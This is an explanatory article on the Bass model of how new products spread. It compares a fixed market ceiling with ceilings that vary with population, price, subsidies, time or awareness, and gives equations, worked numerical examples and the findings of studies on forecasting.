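# Fixed or changing market potential in forecasts of how a new technology spreads

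## The Bass model and its fixed ceiling

Diffusion is the spread of an innovation through a group of people, and a diffusion forecast predicts how many of them will adopt it and when. The mathematics comes from the study of epidemics, since people pass on news of a product by contact much as they pass on an illness. Most such forecasts derive from an equation that the American marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. The equation requires a ceiling, the number of people who could adopt the product, which marketing texts call the market potential. Bass held the ceiling constant. Later researchers have let it vary with population, price, awareness of the product and other factors, and they disagree about how much this improves accuracy.

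A firm has to build a factory and fill a warehouse before it knows what demand will be. If it builds for the busiest year, part of the plant stands idle afterwards, and if it builds for less, it turns buyers away. For this reason, *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models by Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), names capacity planning and inventory management as the models' main practical uses.

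Forecasters sometimes have no sales data to work with. In 1992 a research team had to predict subscriptions to DirecTV, an American satellite television service that had not yet launched. *DIRECTV* describes how the team took the parameters of the Bass model partly from a survey of what people intended to buy and partly from guesses by analogy. The team reports that its forecast was quite close to the actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. *The Bass Model In Action* reports that the United States Department of Energy used the model in 1980 to forecast the adoption of solar batteries, starting from a survey of home builders. The department concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for users to recommend it to each other, and postponed a wide introduction.

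### The equation

Let N be the number of people who have adopted so far, t the time since launch and m the ceiling. In the Bass model the number of new adopters per unit of time is

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

The second bracket, m − N, is the number of people who can still adopt. The first bracket is the rate at which they adopt, and it has two parts. The coefficient of innovation, p, represents outside influence such as advertising, which does not depend on how many people have already adopted. The coefficient of imitation, q, represents the influence of earlier adopters. The equation multiplies q by the penetration, N/m, which is the share of potential adopters who have already adopted. Word of mouth therefore has no effect at launch and approaches its full strength, q, as the market fills up. As N grows, the first bracket rises and the second shrinks, which is why sales usually climb to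 a peak and then decline.

The equation has a closed solution, meaning a formula that gives the number of adopters at any date directly. The derivation, which appears in *Some Dynamic Market Models* (2015), is short. Write F for the penetration N/m. Dividing the equation by m leaves dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F), in which m no longer appears. Separating the variables and splitting the fraction gives

[q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)] dF = (p + q) dt

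Integrating from zero adopters at launch gives the time needed to reach any penetration:

t = ln[(1 + (q/p)F) / (1 − F)] / (p + q)

Solving this for F and multiplying by m gives the number of adopters at time t:

N(t) = m (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

Multiplying out the original equation gives pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N², a quadratic in N that peaks when N = m(q − p)/(2q). Substituting this value into the quadratic gives the size of the peak, m(p + q)²/(4q) new adopters per unit of time, and substituting it into the formula for t gives the date of the peak, t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q). Both formulas hold only if q is larger than p. If p is larger, sales are highest on the first day and fall from then on. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn illustrate this pattern with blockbuster films in *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketing students.

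### A worked example

Suppose a product has a ceiling of one million people, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year. These values are ordinary. The teaching notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give an average p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and an average q between 0.38 and 0.53. New adoption peaks after ln(40)/0.41, or about 9 years, at 1,000,000 × 0.41²/1.6, or about 105,000 people a year. By then 487,500 people have adopted, a little under half the ceiling.

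| Years since launch | Adopters so far | Still to adopt | Rate of adoption among them, per year | New adopters per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 142,000 | 858,000 | 6.7% | 57,000 |
| 9 | 488,000 | 512,000 | 20.5% | 105,000 |
| 15 | 919,000 | 81,000 | 37.8% | 30,000 |
| 20 | 989,000 | 11,000 | 40.6% | 4,500 |

Outside influence matters mostly at the start. At the peak, it accounts for about 5,000 of the 105,000 new adopters a year, and imitation accounts for the rest. But it strongly affects timing, because it supplies the first adopters for others to imitate. Lilien and colleagues work through the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, ten times the value used here, and q = 0.41. With those values, sales peak in less than three years.

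If the ceiling doubles to two million while p and q stay the same, the number of adopters doubles at every date, and so do yearly sales, because N(t) is m multiplied by an expression that does not contain m. Sales now peak at about 210,000 a year, with 975,000 adopters by then. The peak still comes after 9 years, because the formula for t* does not contain m either. A firm that gets only the ceiling wrong will therefore get its planned production wrong by the same proportion, but the timing of the peak right. If it had forecast with a ceiling of one million and fixed p and q beforehand, it would notice the mistake quickly, because first-year sales would be twice the forecast. Usually, though, the firm has to estimate p and q from the same sales figures, and it may then attribute strong early sales to a larger p.

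### Fitting the model and testing it

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters so that its curve lies close to the recorded data. The usual method for diffusion models is nonlinear least squares. The computer tries values of p, q and m, calculates what the model gives for each year, squares the gap between that figure and the recorded one, and adds up the squares. It then adjusts the values until the total is as small as it can make it. For yearly data Lilien and colleagues use a version of the equation in which last year's adopters determine this year's sales:

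n(t) = [p + qN(t − 1)/m][m − N(t − 1)]

Four observations are enough to run the calculation. They nevertheless advise forecasters to set m by some other means, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and to fit only p and q. Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty with far more data. In *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?*, they used yearly figures from 1992 to 2016 for 26 countries but could estimate m directly for only a few. For their main results, they set m for each country at its energy authority's nearest short-term target. Early sales reveal little about the eventual total, and the resulting errors can look like a moving ceiling, which a later section discusses.

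Lilien and colleagues point out that by the time a firm has observed enough sales to estimate the parameters well, it has already made its critical investments. Before launch, the firm can borrow p and q from similar products, but the products with a recorded history are mostly successes, which makes the forecast too favourable.

A close fit does not guarantee a good forecast. Researchers check forecasts with a holdout test, in which they fit the model to the early part of a series, forecast the remaining years, and compare the forecast with what happened. In *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations* (1987), John Norton and Frank Bass estimated their parameters on part of the data and projected shipments for later periods. Researchers in many other fields pick test data at random. With a time series, that would mean using the future to predict the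 past, as Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues explain in their review *Forecasting* (2020), so forecasters usually hold back the end of the series. They can also repeat the test with the cut-off one period later each time, which gives them several forecasts to score. For the product in the worked example, a forecaster might fit the model to the first six years and score its forecast for years seven to ten, which include the peak.

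### Adopters, units, users and population

The N in the Bass equation counts adopters, people who have bought the product at least once. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969; the printer transposed two words of the title) covers only the timing of initial purchases. Sales reports usually count units, which include replacements and second purchases for the same home. The two numbers are nearly the same early in a product's life but diverge later.

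Suppose that everyone in the worked example replaces the product exactly every five years. In year 15, first-time adopters buy about 30,000 units a year. People who first bought in years 0, 5 and 10 buy about 168,000 replacements a year. Total sales are about 198,000 units a year, well above the first-time adoption peak of 105,000. A forecaster who fitted the Bass model to those sales would be estimating a ceiling on units, and could easily mistake the replacements for a growing number of new customers.

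Active users must also be counted separately, because some adopters stop using the product. Langrené and colleagues describe a variant of the Bass model that subtracts a fixed share of current adopters in each period. The number of users then settles below the ceiling m, even though m has not changed.

The population is everyone in the country or market, including people who will never want the product. If the product in the worked example goes on sale in a country of four million households, at the peak it has reached 49% of its ceiling and 12% of households. Newspapers often report the share of households as penetration, and a reader who mistakes this for N/m will think the market has much more room to grow than it does.

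The units of m depend on the data. Bunea and colleagues measure solar adoption in megawatts of installed capacity, so their ceiling is a number of megawatts. *Modeling competition between two pharmaceutical drugs using innovation diffusion models* (Guseo and Mortarino, 2015) fits its equations to sales of two antidiabetic drugs in Italy, counted in packages. One patient can buy many packages over the years, so a ceiling on packages can rise without any new patients if existing patients stay on the treatment longer.

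### Two meanings of the ceiling

Even when everyone measures the ceiling in people, it can mean two things. The ultimate ceiling is the total number of people who will have adopted by the time diffusion ends. It is constant by definition, although nobody knows it for certain until then. The current ceiling is the number of people who could adopt at a given date, given the prices, awareness and availability at the time. It can rise when the price falls or when shops in a new region stock the product, and it can also fall.

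Textbooks define m as the ultimate ceiling. Lilien and colleagues define it as the number of customers in the target segment, "all of whom will eventually adopt the product", and Langrené and colleagues call it the ultimate number of adopters. *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) distinguishes the market potential from the market volume, the number of people who can afford the product. The current ceiling is closer to the market volume. In that paper's model, Bass-type diffusion at a given price levels off at the market volume, which equals the market potential only in a homogeneous market.

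Guseo and Mortarino illustrate how easily the meanings are confused. They define m as the limit that cumulative sales approach over time, which is the ultimate ceiling, and then call the assumption that it stays the same throughout the life cycle "almost always unrealistic". But a limit of that kind cannot change during the life cycle, since it describes only the end of it. Their objection applies to the current ceiling, because people cannot adopt a product they have not heard of, and awareness takes time to spread. Their model contains both ceilings. The current ceiling, m(t), rises with awareness towards a constant, K, which is the ultimate ceiling. They and Bass agree that the final total is a single number.

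The Bass equation uses m both as the level at which adoption stops and to calculate the number of people open to persuasion today, m − N. A forecaster who uses it therefore assumes that the current ceiling equals the ultimate ceiling from the start, so that everyone who will ever adopt could already do so on launch day. The remaining dispute is over whether this is true. It may be nearly true of a cheap, well-advertised gadget, but it is hard to believe of a product that only the rich can afford at first.

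The choice of ceiling can make a large difference to forecast sales. If only half of the eventual million adopters in the worked example can afford the product at first, m becomes 500,000 and sales at launch are 5,000 a year instead of 10,000. Once 100,000 people have adopted, sales are 36,000 a year instead of 45,000. The gap is proportionally smaller because those 100,000 adopters are 20% of the lower ceiling instead of 10%, so the imitation term doubles and offsets part of the loss. Because changing the ceiling also changes the strength of word of mouth, it is difficult to judge by eye how a moving ceiling will affect a forecast.

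Conversely, a forecaster who refits the model every year may find a larger m each time even though the ultimate ceiling has not changed, because the early data were too thin to reveal it. A rising estimate therefore does not by itself show that the market is growing.

### Why the constant ceiling became the default

A constant ceiling adds one parameter to p and q, for a total of three, and a forecaster with six or eight yearly figures cannot estimate many more. The awareness-based ceiling that Guseo and Mortarino use raises the total to five for a single product, because the spread of awareness has two coefficients of its own. Bunea and colleagues attribute the Bass model's success to its small number of parameters and its clear causal mechanism, in which media and word of mouth explain the whole curve.

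The closed solution also helped, because anyone can put three numbers into a formula and read off the date and size of the peak. This is now a much weaker argument against moving ceilings, since Guseo and Mortarino prove that their equations have a closed solution whatever path the ceiling m(t) takes. They obtain it by adding a term for the growth of the ceiling, which later sections explain.

The strongest reason for keeping the ceiling fixed was the model's record. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables in 1969, and with historical data it gave good predictions of the size and date of the sales peak. In *Diffusion of New Products* (1995), Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Bass called the model an empirical generalisation, meaning a regularity that repeats over many products, services and countries. This is impressive evidence about the shape of diffusion but weaker evidence about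 forecasts, because the data for a finished product history already include the plateau that the fitted ceiling has to match. Critics of the constant ceiling mostly have unfinished histories in mind, where a forecaster in year five, for example, has no plateau to match. *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021), a study of smartphone sales, objects to the levelling-off that a constant ceiling predicts but concedes that the alternatives need more parameters.

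Using data up to 2006, Mariangela Guidolin and Cinzia Mortarino concluded that the solar markets of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had already entered their mature phase. Bunea and colleagues later reported that more than 95% of the world's solar capacity up to the time of their own study was installed after 2007. Installations grew dramatically in every country they examined, possibly because governments had begun to subsidise demand. A firm that had planned its factories on the 2006 figures would have built far too little capacity. Bunea and colleagues accept that the earlier conclusion was correct given the model, and they blame the complexity of the solar market rather than the Bass model itself.

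## Ceilings tied to population, price, income or policy

Subsidies may have brought buyers into the solar market who were not reflected in the sales figures up to 2006. If forecasters can measure what brings buyers in, such as a subsidy or a falling price, they can make the ceiling depend on it. Mahajan and Peterson (1978) made an early proposal of this kind in *Innovation Diffusion in a Dynamic Potential Adopter Population*. They called a constant ceiling "tenuous" for most innovations.

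Chen (1999), in a thesis on the Bass model, lists several reasons besides lower prices and wider availability for a ceiling to change. Improvements give a product new uses, population and incomes change, and demand for a production technology depends on demand for what it is used to make.

### The ceiling as a function of measured variables

Mahajan and Peterson's model keeps the structure of the Bass equation and replaces m with m(t):

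dN/dt = [p + qN/m(t)][m(t) − N], where m(t) = f(S(t))

S(t) is a list of measured quantities, and f is the rule the forecaster thinks connects them to the number of possible adopters. In *Discontinuous Innovation Diffusion Analysis* (1990), Govindarajan and Ramaswamy include socio-economic conditions, price changes, government actions and marketing efforts in the list. Other researchers have used the number of shops that stock the product or, for compact discs, the number of people who own a player.

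Mahajan and Peterson illustrated the model with two data sets. The ceiling for United Nations membership depended on the number of countries in the world, and the ceiling for washing machines in the United States depended on the number of houses started. According to Chen, the model fitted both series well, but Mahajan and Peterson did not compare it with a Bass model with a constant ceiling. The illustrations therefore show that a forecaster can estimate such a model, but not whether a changing ceiling works better than a constant one. Anyone reusing the equations should also consult the one-page correction, Mahajan and Peterson's *Erratum to "Innovation Diffusion in a Dynamic Potential Adopter Population"* (1982).

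Later authors write the equation in two ways, which give different forecasts. The version above divides N by the current ceiling, so a higher ceiling lowers penetration and weakens word of mouth. Govindarajan and Ramaswamy instead multiply N by a constant, b, so word of mouth depends only on how many people have adopted. If the ceiling for the product in the worked example rises by 10% at the peak, yearly sales go from 105,000 to 115,000 in the first version and to 126,000 in the second.

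Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, fitted a static model with a constant ceiling and a dynamic model with a flexible one to the spread of semi-dwarf wheat varieties in the United States. The dynamic model fitted better, but it also allowed the technology to change and farmers to abandon it, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the flexible ceiling alone.

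### Population

A growing population is the simplest reason for a ceiling to rise. Centrone, Goia and Salinelli (2007), in *Demographic processes in a model of innovation diffusion with dynamic market*, let people enter and leave the groups of adopters and non-adopters. They assumed the market grows exponentially and tested the model on mobile phone data from several countries. Their main theoretical result is that diffusion never saturates such a market.

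One extra term in the Bass equation is enough to see why. Suppose that newcomers join the market at a rate b, as a share of its current size, and that none of them owns the product yet. They dilute penetration, F, by bF a year:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − bF

People leaving the market do not have this effect if adopters and non-adopters leave at the same rate. Penetration stops rising when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens below 100%. In the worked example with newcomers at 2% a year, it settles at about 95%, and first-time sales then continue indefinitely at about 1.9% of the market's size a year.

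The table compares the worked example with a version in which the ceiling starts at one million and grows by 2% a year, with nobody leaving.

| Years since launch | New adopters per year, constant ceiling | New adopters per year, ceiling growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 57,000 | 61,000 |
| 9 | 105,000 | 125,000 |
| 15 | 30,000 | 67,000 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 36,000 |

The difference is too small to matter for the first five years. By year 20, sales with the growing ceiling are eight times those with the fixed one, because most of the original million have bought and newcomers make up much of the remaining demand. Growth of 2% a year is fast for a national population. At 0.5% a year, the ceiling would be less than 5% higher by year 9, which is well within the error of most forecasts.

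### Price and income

Price and income can explain why a product that was once a luxury ends up in most homes, but population seldom changes fast enough to do so. Franses (1994) traces the first model whose saturation level depends on such variables to a 1967 paper by Chow, which predates the Bass model. Franses adds that consumers may revise the saturation level when a product's technical quality changes or its price falls permanently.

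Horsky (1990), in *A Diffusion Model Incorporating Product Benefits, Price, Income and Information*, derived the ceiling from the choices of individual buyers. Many household durables, such as dishwashers and microwave ovens, save time, and time is worth more to people who earn more. Each person therefore has a reservation price, the most they would pay, which depends on the product's benefits and on their wage. Horsky assumed a particular statistical distribution of wages (the extreme value distribution) and obtained a formula for the number of people whose reservation price exceeds the market price. Radas (2005), in *Diffusion Models in Marketing*, gives it in a form equivalent to

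m(t) = θM(t) / (1 + e^(−[Kw(t) + k − P(t)]/δ(t)))

Here M is the population, θ the fraction of it that could ever be interested, w the average wage, P the price, and δ a measure of how widely people differ. K measures the time the product saves and k its other benefits, so the product is worth Kw + k to a person earning the average wage. New adoptions equal (p + qN)(m(t) − N), as before.

Suppose the product is worth $500 to a person on the average wage and δ is $100. Then 12% of interested people are potential adopters at a price of $700, 50% at $500 and 88% at $300. A steady fall in price from $700 to $300 therefore produces an S-shaped rise in the ceiling, and sales could follow an S-shaped path even if nobody imitated anyone. A forecaster who fitted the ordinary Bass model to those sales would attribute the whole curve to word of mouth.

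Horsky tested the model on first-purchase sales, household incomes and the share of each income class that owned the product. Income and price affected adoption, and so did delays by people who were unaware of the product, doubted its quality or expected it to get cheaper. But previous adopters affected these delays in only some product categories, and usually weakly. This fits poorly with the Bass model, in which imitation accounts for most adoption.

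By contrast, Jain and Rao (1990), in *Effect of Price on the Demand for Durables*, studied four durable products and found that the Bass model understates the imitation coefficient q when it treats price wrongly. In one of their two equations, the ceiling is mP(t)^(−η), where η is the price elasticity, so with η = 0.5, halving the price raises the ceiling by 41%. In the other, the ceiling stays at m, and price changes the share of the remaining potential adopters who buy in a given year. They concluded that price influences whether people buy and diffusion governs when they buy, which, if correct, would put price in the ceiling.

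### Subsidies

A subsidy lowers the price that the buyer pays, so it can bring in people who could not otherwise afford the product. On this argument, Shriwastav and Gupta (2026), in *Non-Linear Diffusion Dynamics with Variable Market Capacity*, make the ceiling depend on government policy. They object to models in which a subsidy only hurries existing customers along, and to models in which it takes full effect at once, since people need time to hear about a scheme and trust it. Their framework has two linked equations. One gives new adoptions as a function of N and m, as in the Bass model. The other gives the growth of the ceiling:

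dm/dt = G(m, policy(t))

In their review of earlier work, they attribute one simple rule for this growth to Bassamboo and Örmeci. The rule is dm/dt = ρ(L − m), where m is the current ceiling, L is the long-run ceiling, and ρ is the speed at which m approaches L. If a subsidy raises L from one million to 1.5 million and ρ is 0.35 a year, about half of the extra 500,000 people become potential adopters within two years, and about three quarters within four.

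Shriwastav and Gupta apply their model to electric vehicles, solar power and energy-efficient appliances, and report that its simulations closely match actual trends. This is encouraging, but many models can fit a rising curve. Settling their objection would require comparing their model with one in which the subsidy changes only the speed of adoption.

When a subsidy ends, the ceiling m(t) in any equation of this type can fall below N, the number of people who have already adopted. Predicted sales, which depend on m(t) − N, then become negative, although people do not return their solar panels afterwards. The forecaster has to either set sales to zero until the ceiling rises above N again or keep counting existing adopters towards the ceiling.

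### Price as a change of speed

The main rival treatment leaves the ceiling alone. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, introduced the generalised Bass model, in which price and advertising multiply the rate of adoption:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)x(t), where x(t) = 1 + β₁P′(t)/P(t) + β₂A′(t)/A(t)

P′/P is the proportional change in price per year, and A′/A is the same for advertising. β₁ is negative, so a falling price raises x above one. If β₁ is −2 and the price falls by 5% a year, x is 1.1, and people adopt 10% faster than they would at a steady price. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore treat the constant ceiling as an assumption this model shares with the original.

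The generalised model in the 1994 paper explains why the plain Bass model fits many products well without including prices or advertising, even though both affect sales. If price falls by the same percentage every year, x is a constant, and multiplying the equation by a constant is the same as multiplying both p and q by it. The result is an ordinary Bass curve whose fitted p and q absorb the effect of the price trend. The same reasoning limits what a measured driver can add to any forecast. Chen points out that Mahajan and Peterson's variables also add little predictive power if they stay roughly constant or change at a constant rate.

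Integrating x over time shows what a change in price does in the generalised model. The solution is the usual Bass formula with t replaced by

X(t) = t + β₁ ln(P(t)/P(0)) + β₂ ln(A(t)/A(0))

A price cut moves the product further along its adoption curve without changing the final number of adopters. With β₁ = −2, a 22% cut moves it ahead by half a year.

This is plausible for small changes and much less so for large ones. If the price rose tenfold after launch, the model would predict a delay in diffusion of about 4.6 years, after which everyone would still buy. x(t) depends only on changes in price, not on the level of the launch price. Bass, Krishnan and Jain compared their model with other ways of including price and advertising, and nevertheless reported theoretical and empirical support for it. Dipak Jain also co-wrote the 1990 study whose results favoured an effect on the ceiling.

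### How data could tell the two apart

If a price cut only brings purchases forward, later sales will be lower because some of next year's customers have already bought. If it raises the ceiling, sales should stay above their previous path. The table shows both cases for the worked example, in which the firm cuts its price at the start of year 11, shortly after the peak. The cut either moves the curve forward by half a year or raises the ceiling by 10%.

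| Year | New adopters, no price cut | Cut changes speed only | Cut raises ceiling by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 95,000 | 138,000 | 111,000 |
| 12 | 82,000 | 73,000 | 98,000 |
| 13 | 65,000 | 57,000 | 81,000 |
| 14 | 50,000 | 43,000 | 63,000 |
| 15 | 36,000 | 31,000 | 47,000 |

In the first year, a price cut increases sales far more if it speeds up adoption than if it raises the ceiling. From the second year onwards, sales in the faster-adoption case are below what they would have been without the cut, while sales under the larger ceiling stay well above that level.

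The test works poorly before the peak. If the firm makes the same cut at the start of year 4, the change in speed gives sales of 57,000 in year 5 and 74,000 in year 6, compared with 50,000 and 65,000 without the cut. The larger ceiling gives 52,000 and 69,000. The change in speed also raises sales at this stage because sales are still climbing, and faster spread brings the higher years forward. Sales fall below the original path only from about year 9. Forecasters in the first few years of a product's life, who most need to know which effect is at work, therefore cannot use this test.

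A statistical version of the test puts both effects into one equation. Kamakura and Balasubramanian (1988), in *Long-term view of the diffusion of durables*, studied the role of price by testing nested models, meaning models that are special cases of a larger one. Radas gives the larger one as

n(t) = [p + qN]P(t)^β₁ [ΘM(t)P(t)^β₂ − N]

Θ is the share of the population, M, that would eventually adopt if price had no effect. The exponent β₁ measures how price affects the speed of adoption, so it has a different meaning from the coefficient in the generalised Bass model. The exponent β₂ measures how price affects the ceiling. Price affects only speed if β₂ is zero and only the ceiling if β₁ is zero. If both are zero, only population changes the ceiling. The forecaster estimates the full equation and checks whether dropping either exponent makes the fit noticeably worse.

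The two exponents are difficult to separate in practice. The price of a new durable often falls smoothly for years, so it closely tracks time, which the diffusion curve already uses. Chen warns that estimates can become unstable or illogical when researchers let one marketing variable act on several parameters at once. Abrupt changes, such as a tax rise or a subsidy with a fixed closing date, are more informative. A slump below the old trend after a subsidy closes suggests that the subsidy brought purchases forward, although buyers waiting for the next subsidy would produce the same pattern.

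### Forecasting the drivers

If the ceiling depends on price, forecasting next year's sales requires a value for next year's price. Chen raises this practical objection to extended Bass models in general, since the forecaster must also predict the extra variables. A monopolist can plan its own price, but a firm cannot plan its competitors' prices. Radas similarly objects that these models assume external influences will follow a predictable path for years, when managers in fact change their plans in response to the market.

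A forecast that ties the ceiling to price can fail when prices change unexpectedly, as they did in the Indian personal computer market of the 1980s. Govindarajan and Ramaswamy report that prices crashed in 1986, when the government took an interest in computers, then began rising in late 1987 and were close to their level before the crash by June 1988. A government budget had raised the price of IBM-compatible machines by about 33%, and a world shortage had raised the cost of memory chips more than fivefold. Buyers installed more microcomputers in 1988 than in any earlier year, but far fewer than the 55,000 to 60,000 that the industry expected. A model with a price-dependent ceiling might have explained the shortfall afterwards, but predicting it in 1986 would have required foreseeing the budget and the chip shortage.

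Some drivers are hard to measure even for past years. In a 1985 model by Shlomo Kalish, the ceiling depends on price and on how much people know about the product. When Kalish fitted the model to a durable good, he had no data on awareness, so he had to use price alone.

The best reply to the objection is that population is much easier to predict. Almost everyone who will be an adult in ten years has already been born, and official statisticians publish projections that any forecaster can use. Chen counts population among the variables that take extra effort, but that effort is small compared with predicting a competitor's prices. Some other kinds of population are harder to predict. The number of countries jumped when colonies became independent, and the number of new houses swings with the economy. The reply also helps least where forecasters most need help, because population changes the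 ceiling slowly, while price and policy can change it within a year.

Price can affect adoption without improving forecasts, and most early research did not test whether it improved them. Bottomley and Fildes (1998), in *The role of prices in models of innovation diffusion*, noted that earlier studies had judged price models by how well they fitted historical data. They instead compared the predictions of several such models with those of the Bass model and more flexible diffusion models. When the data series was short and the forecast reached far ahead, as is usual in practice, including price rarely gave better forecasts than the simpler models.

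This result should carry more weight than the good fits, because an extra variable almost always improves the fit. It is consistent with the difficulties already described, since a short series contains too few price changes to estimate their effect well, and p and q already absorb a smooth price trend. A firm that wants a single forecast for an unfinished diffusion is therefore usually better off leaving price out. A firm choosing between two prices, or a government deciding on a subsidy, still needs a model that contains the variable it controls. Mistaking an effect on the speed of adoption for an effect on the ceiling, or the reverse, is then a serious error, because the distinction determines whether the extra customers are new or would have bought later anyway.

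## Ceilings written as a function of time

A forecaster who ties the ceiling to price or policy has to forecast price or policy first. Other models avoid this by letting the ceiling follow a set curve over time. The forecaster chooses the shape of the curve and estimates its parameters from the sales figures along with p and q, so the model needs no outside data. The drawback is that time is a proxy for everything that makes a market grow. A firm cannot use such a model to predict the effect of cutting its price, and the forecasts depend on the assumption that whatever has been raising the ceiling will keep raising it in the same way.

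### Exponential, levelling-off and logistic ceilings

The simplest moving ceiling grows at a constant rate:

m(t) = m₀e^(δt)

Here m₀ is the ceiling at launch and δ is the growth rate. *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* cites a 1981 paper by Sharif and Ramanathan for this form and notes that the Bass equation still has an exact solution with this ceiling. With δ = 0.03, the ceiling in the worked example would rise from one million to 1.16 million after five years and 1.82 million after twenty.

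Other ceilings rise quickly at first and then level off:

m(t) = M(1 − e^(−δt))

M is the level that the ceiling approaches. Kim, Bridges and Srivastava used a similar formula in 1999, with the number of competing firms in place of time. The time-based formula sets the ceiling to zero on launch day, which would mean that nobody could buy the product. A forecaster can avoid this by using the rule dm/dt = ρ(L − m), which the previous section applied to subsidies. Its solution, m(t) = L − (L − m₀)e^(−ρt), rises towards L in the same way but can start from any level m₀.

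Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, let the limit itself follow an S-shaped curve. They were modelling populations, whose limits rise as people invent new technologies and spread them. One way to write such a limit is

m(t) = m₁ + m₂/(1 + e^(−a(t − T)))

where m₁ is the old limit, m₂ the amount added to it, T the date by which half of the addition has arrived, and a the speed of the change. Meyer and Ausubel reanalysed the growth of the English and Japanese populations as two pulses separated by one change of limit, and judged that both cases appeared to verify the model. Two national populations are a thin test, and neither involves a product. The form would suit a market that expands once, for example after a technical improvement makes a specialist tool usable by the general public. *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* cites Meyer and Ausubel's paper as a source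 for the exponential ceiling, but a limit of this kind stops rising.

### A ceiling built from awareness

Guseo and Guidolin (2009), in *Modelling a dynamic market potential*, derive their curve from an account of how people hear about a product. They treat buying as a process inside a communication network that grows over time. The size of the network determines how many people could adopt.

A population of n people has n² possible links, one for every ordered pair, including each person's link to themselves. A link is active once information about the product has passed along it. In each period, advertising or other outside information activates an inactive link with probability p_c, and word of mouth activates it with probability q_c multiplied by the share of nearby links that are already active.

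The next step is to average over the whole network, replacing the share of active links nearby with the share of active links overall, ν. The result is the Bass equation again:

dν/dt = (p_c + q_cν)(1 − ν)

In the full version, links can also fail when people forget the product or hear bad reports of it. Sales data cannot identify all four resulting coefficients, so a forecaster has to fix one of them. Published applications usually set both kinds of loss to zero.

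The last step converts links into people. A group of k people who are all connected to each other has k² links, so the number of informed people is the square root of the number of active links. In a network of 1,000 people there are a million possible links, and when 250,000 of them are active, 500 people know about the product. Only some of them will ever be interested, so the ceiling is a scaled-down version of that number:

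m(t) = K√ν(t), where ν(t) = p_c(1 − E)/(p_c + q_cE) and E = e^(−(p_c + q_c)t)

K is the ultimate ceiling. Because of the square root, the current ceiling rises steeply at first, reaching 10% of K when 1% of the links are active. How fast it rises depends on how well the product is publicised. With p_c = 0.15 and q_c = 0.9, the ceiling reaches half of K after 1.1 periods and 90% after 3.3. With p_c = 0.01 and q_c = 0.06, it reaches those levels after 17 and 49 periods.

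| Ceiling | Level at launch | Long-run level | Parameters that describe the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | m | m | 1 |
| Exponential | m₀ | No limit | 2 |
| Levelling off from zero | 0 | M | 2 |
| Logistic | Slightly above m₁ | m₁ + m₂ | 4 |
| Awareness (Guseo-Guidolin) | 0 | K | 3 |

The derivation makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that anyone can be linked to anyone else. To relax this assumption, Guseo and Schuster (2016), in *Modelling Dynamic Market Potential*, mixed a fully connected network with one in which people are linked only along a line. Their model fitted sales of a cholesterol drug in central Italy significantly better than the original model did. They also point out that a forecaster could estimate the exponent on ν instead of fixing it at one half.

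The square root is hard to justify as a description of how people become informed. *Modelling a dynamic market potential as function of knowledge in innovation diffusion*, which derives the ceiling, says that a model of informed people would be much the same as a model of links. But if people became informed along a Bass curve of their own, the ceiling would be K times that curve, with no square root. Whether the model counts links or informed people therefore affects how fast the ceiling rises in the first months.

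### Two ways to put m(t) into the Bass equation

A forecaster can put any of these curves into the Bass equation for new adopters by simply replacing m with m(t), as Mahajan and Peterson did. In the resulting model, everyone who joins the pool of potential adopters starts as a non-adopter and then adopts at the same rate as everyone else in it.

Guseo and Guidolin add another term to the equation, the growth term. With z(t) for the number of adopters so far, which earlier equations called N, their version is

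dz/dt = (p + qz/m(t))(m(t) − z) + z(t)m′(t)/m(t)

Here m′(t) is the number of people by which the ceiling grows per year. The extra term makes the equation easy to solve. Let w be penetration, z/m. By the quotient rule, the yearly change in w is dz/dt divided by m, minus zm′/m². The growth term contributes exactly zm′/m² to the first of these quantities, so the two cancel and leave

dw/dt = (p + qw)(1 − w)

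This is the ordinary Bass equation for penetration. The number of adopters is therefore

z(t) = m(t)w(t)

with w(t) the Bass curve from the first section. Guseo and Mortarino later extended this solution to two competing drugs. With simple replacement, most ceilings leave the forecaster to solve the equation numerically.

The growth term, m′(t)w(t), also implies that a share w of newcomers adopt as soon as they join the pool. If 77% of potential adopters already own the product and 43,000 people join the pool in a year, about 33,000 of them buy at once and 10,000 join the undecided. Simple replacement would put all 43,000 among the undecided.

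Immediate adoption is plausible for some newcomers, such as a family that has wanted a dishwasher for years and can now afford one. It is much less plausible for newcomers in a region where nobody has yet seen the product, since penetration there starts at zero whatever it is elsewhere. The assumption causes little error soon after launch, when w is small, but near saturation it turns almost all growth in the ceiling into immediate sales.

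The growth term also makes sales respond abruptly to changes in the ceiling. Guseo, Dalla Valle and colleagues note in a 2013 working paper, *Emergence of a Pharmaceutical Drug as New Entrant in a Category*, that the term raises sales when m′(t) is positive and lowers them when it is negative. Suppose the ceiling in the worked example stays at one million until year 20 and then starts to shrink by 1% a year. The ordinary Bass part of the equation gives sales of 4,500 a year and the growth term subtracts 9,900, so the forecast is −5,400 a year. With simple replacement, sales turn negative only once the ceiling has fallen below the number of existing adopters.

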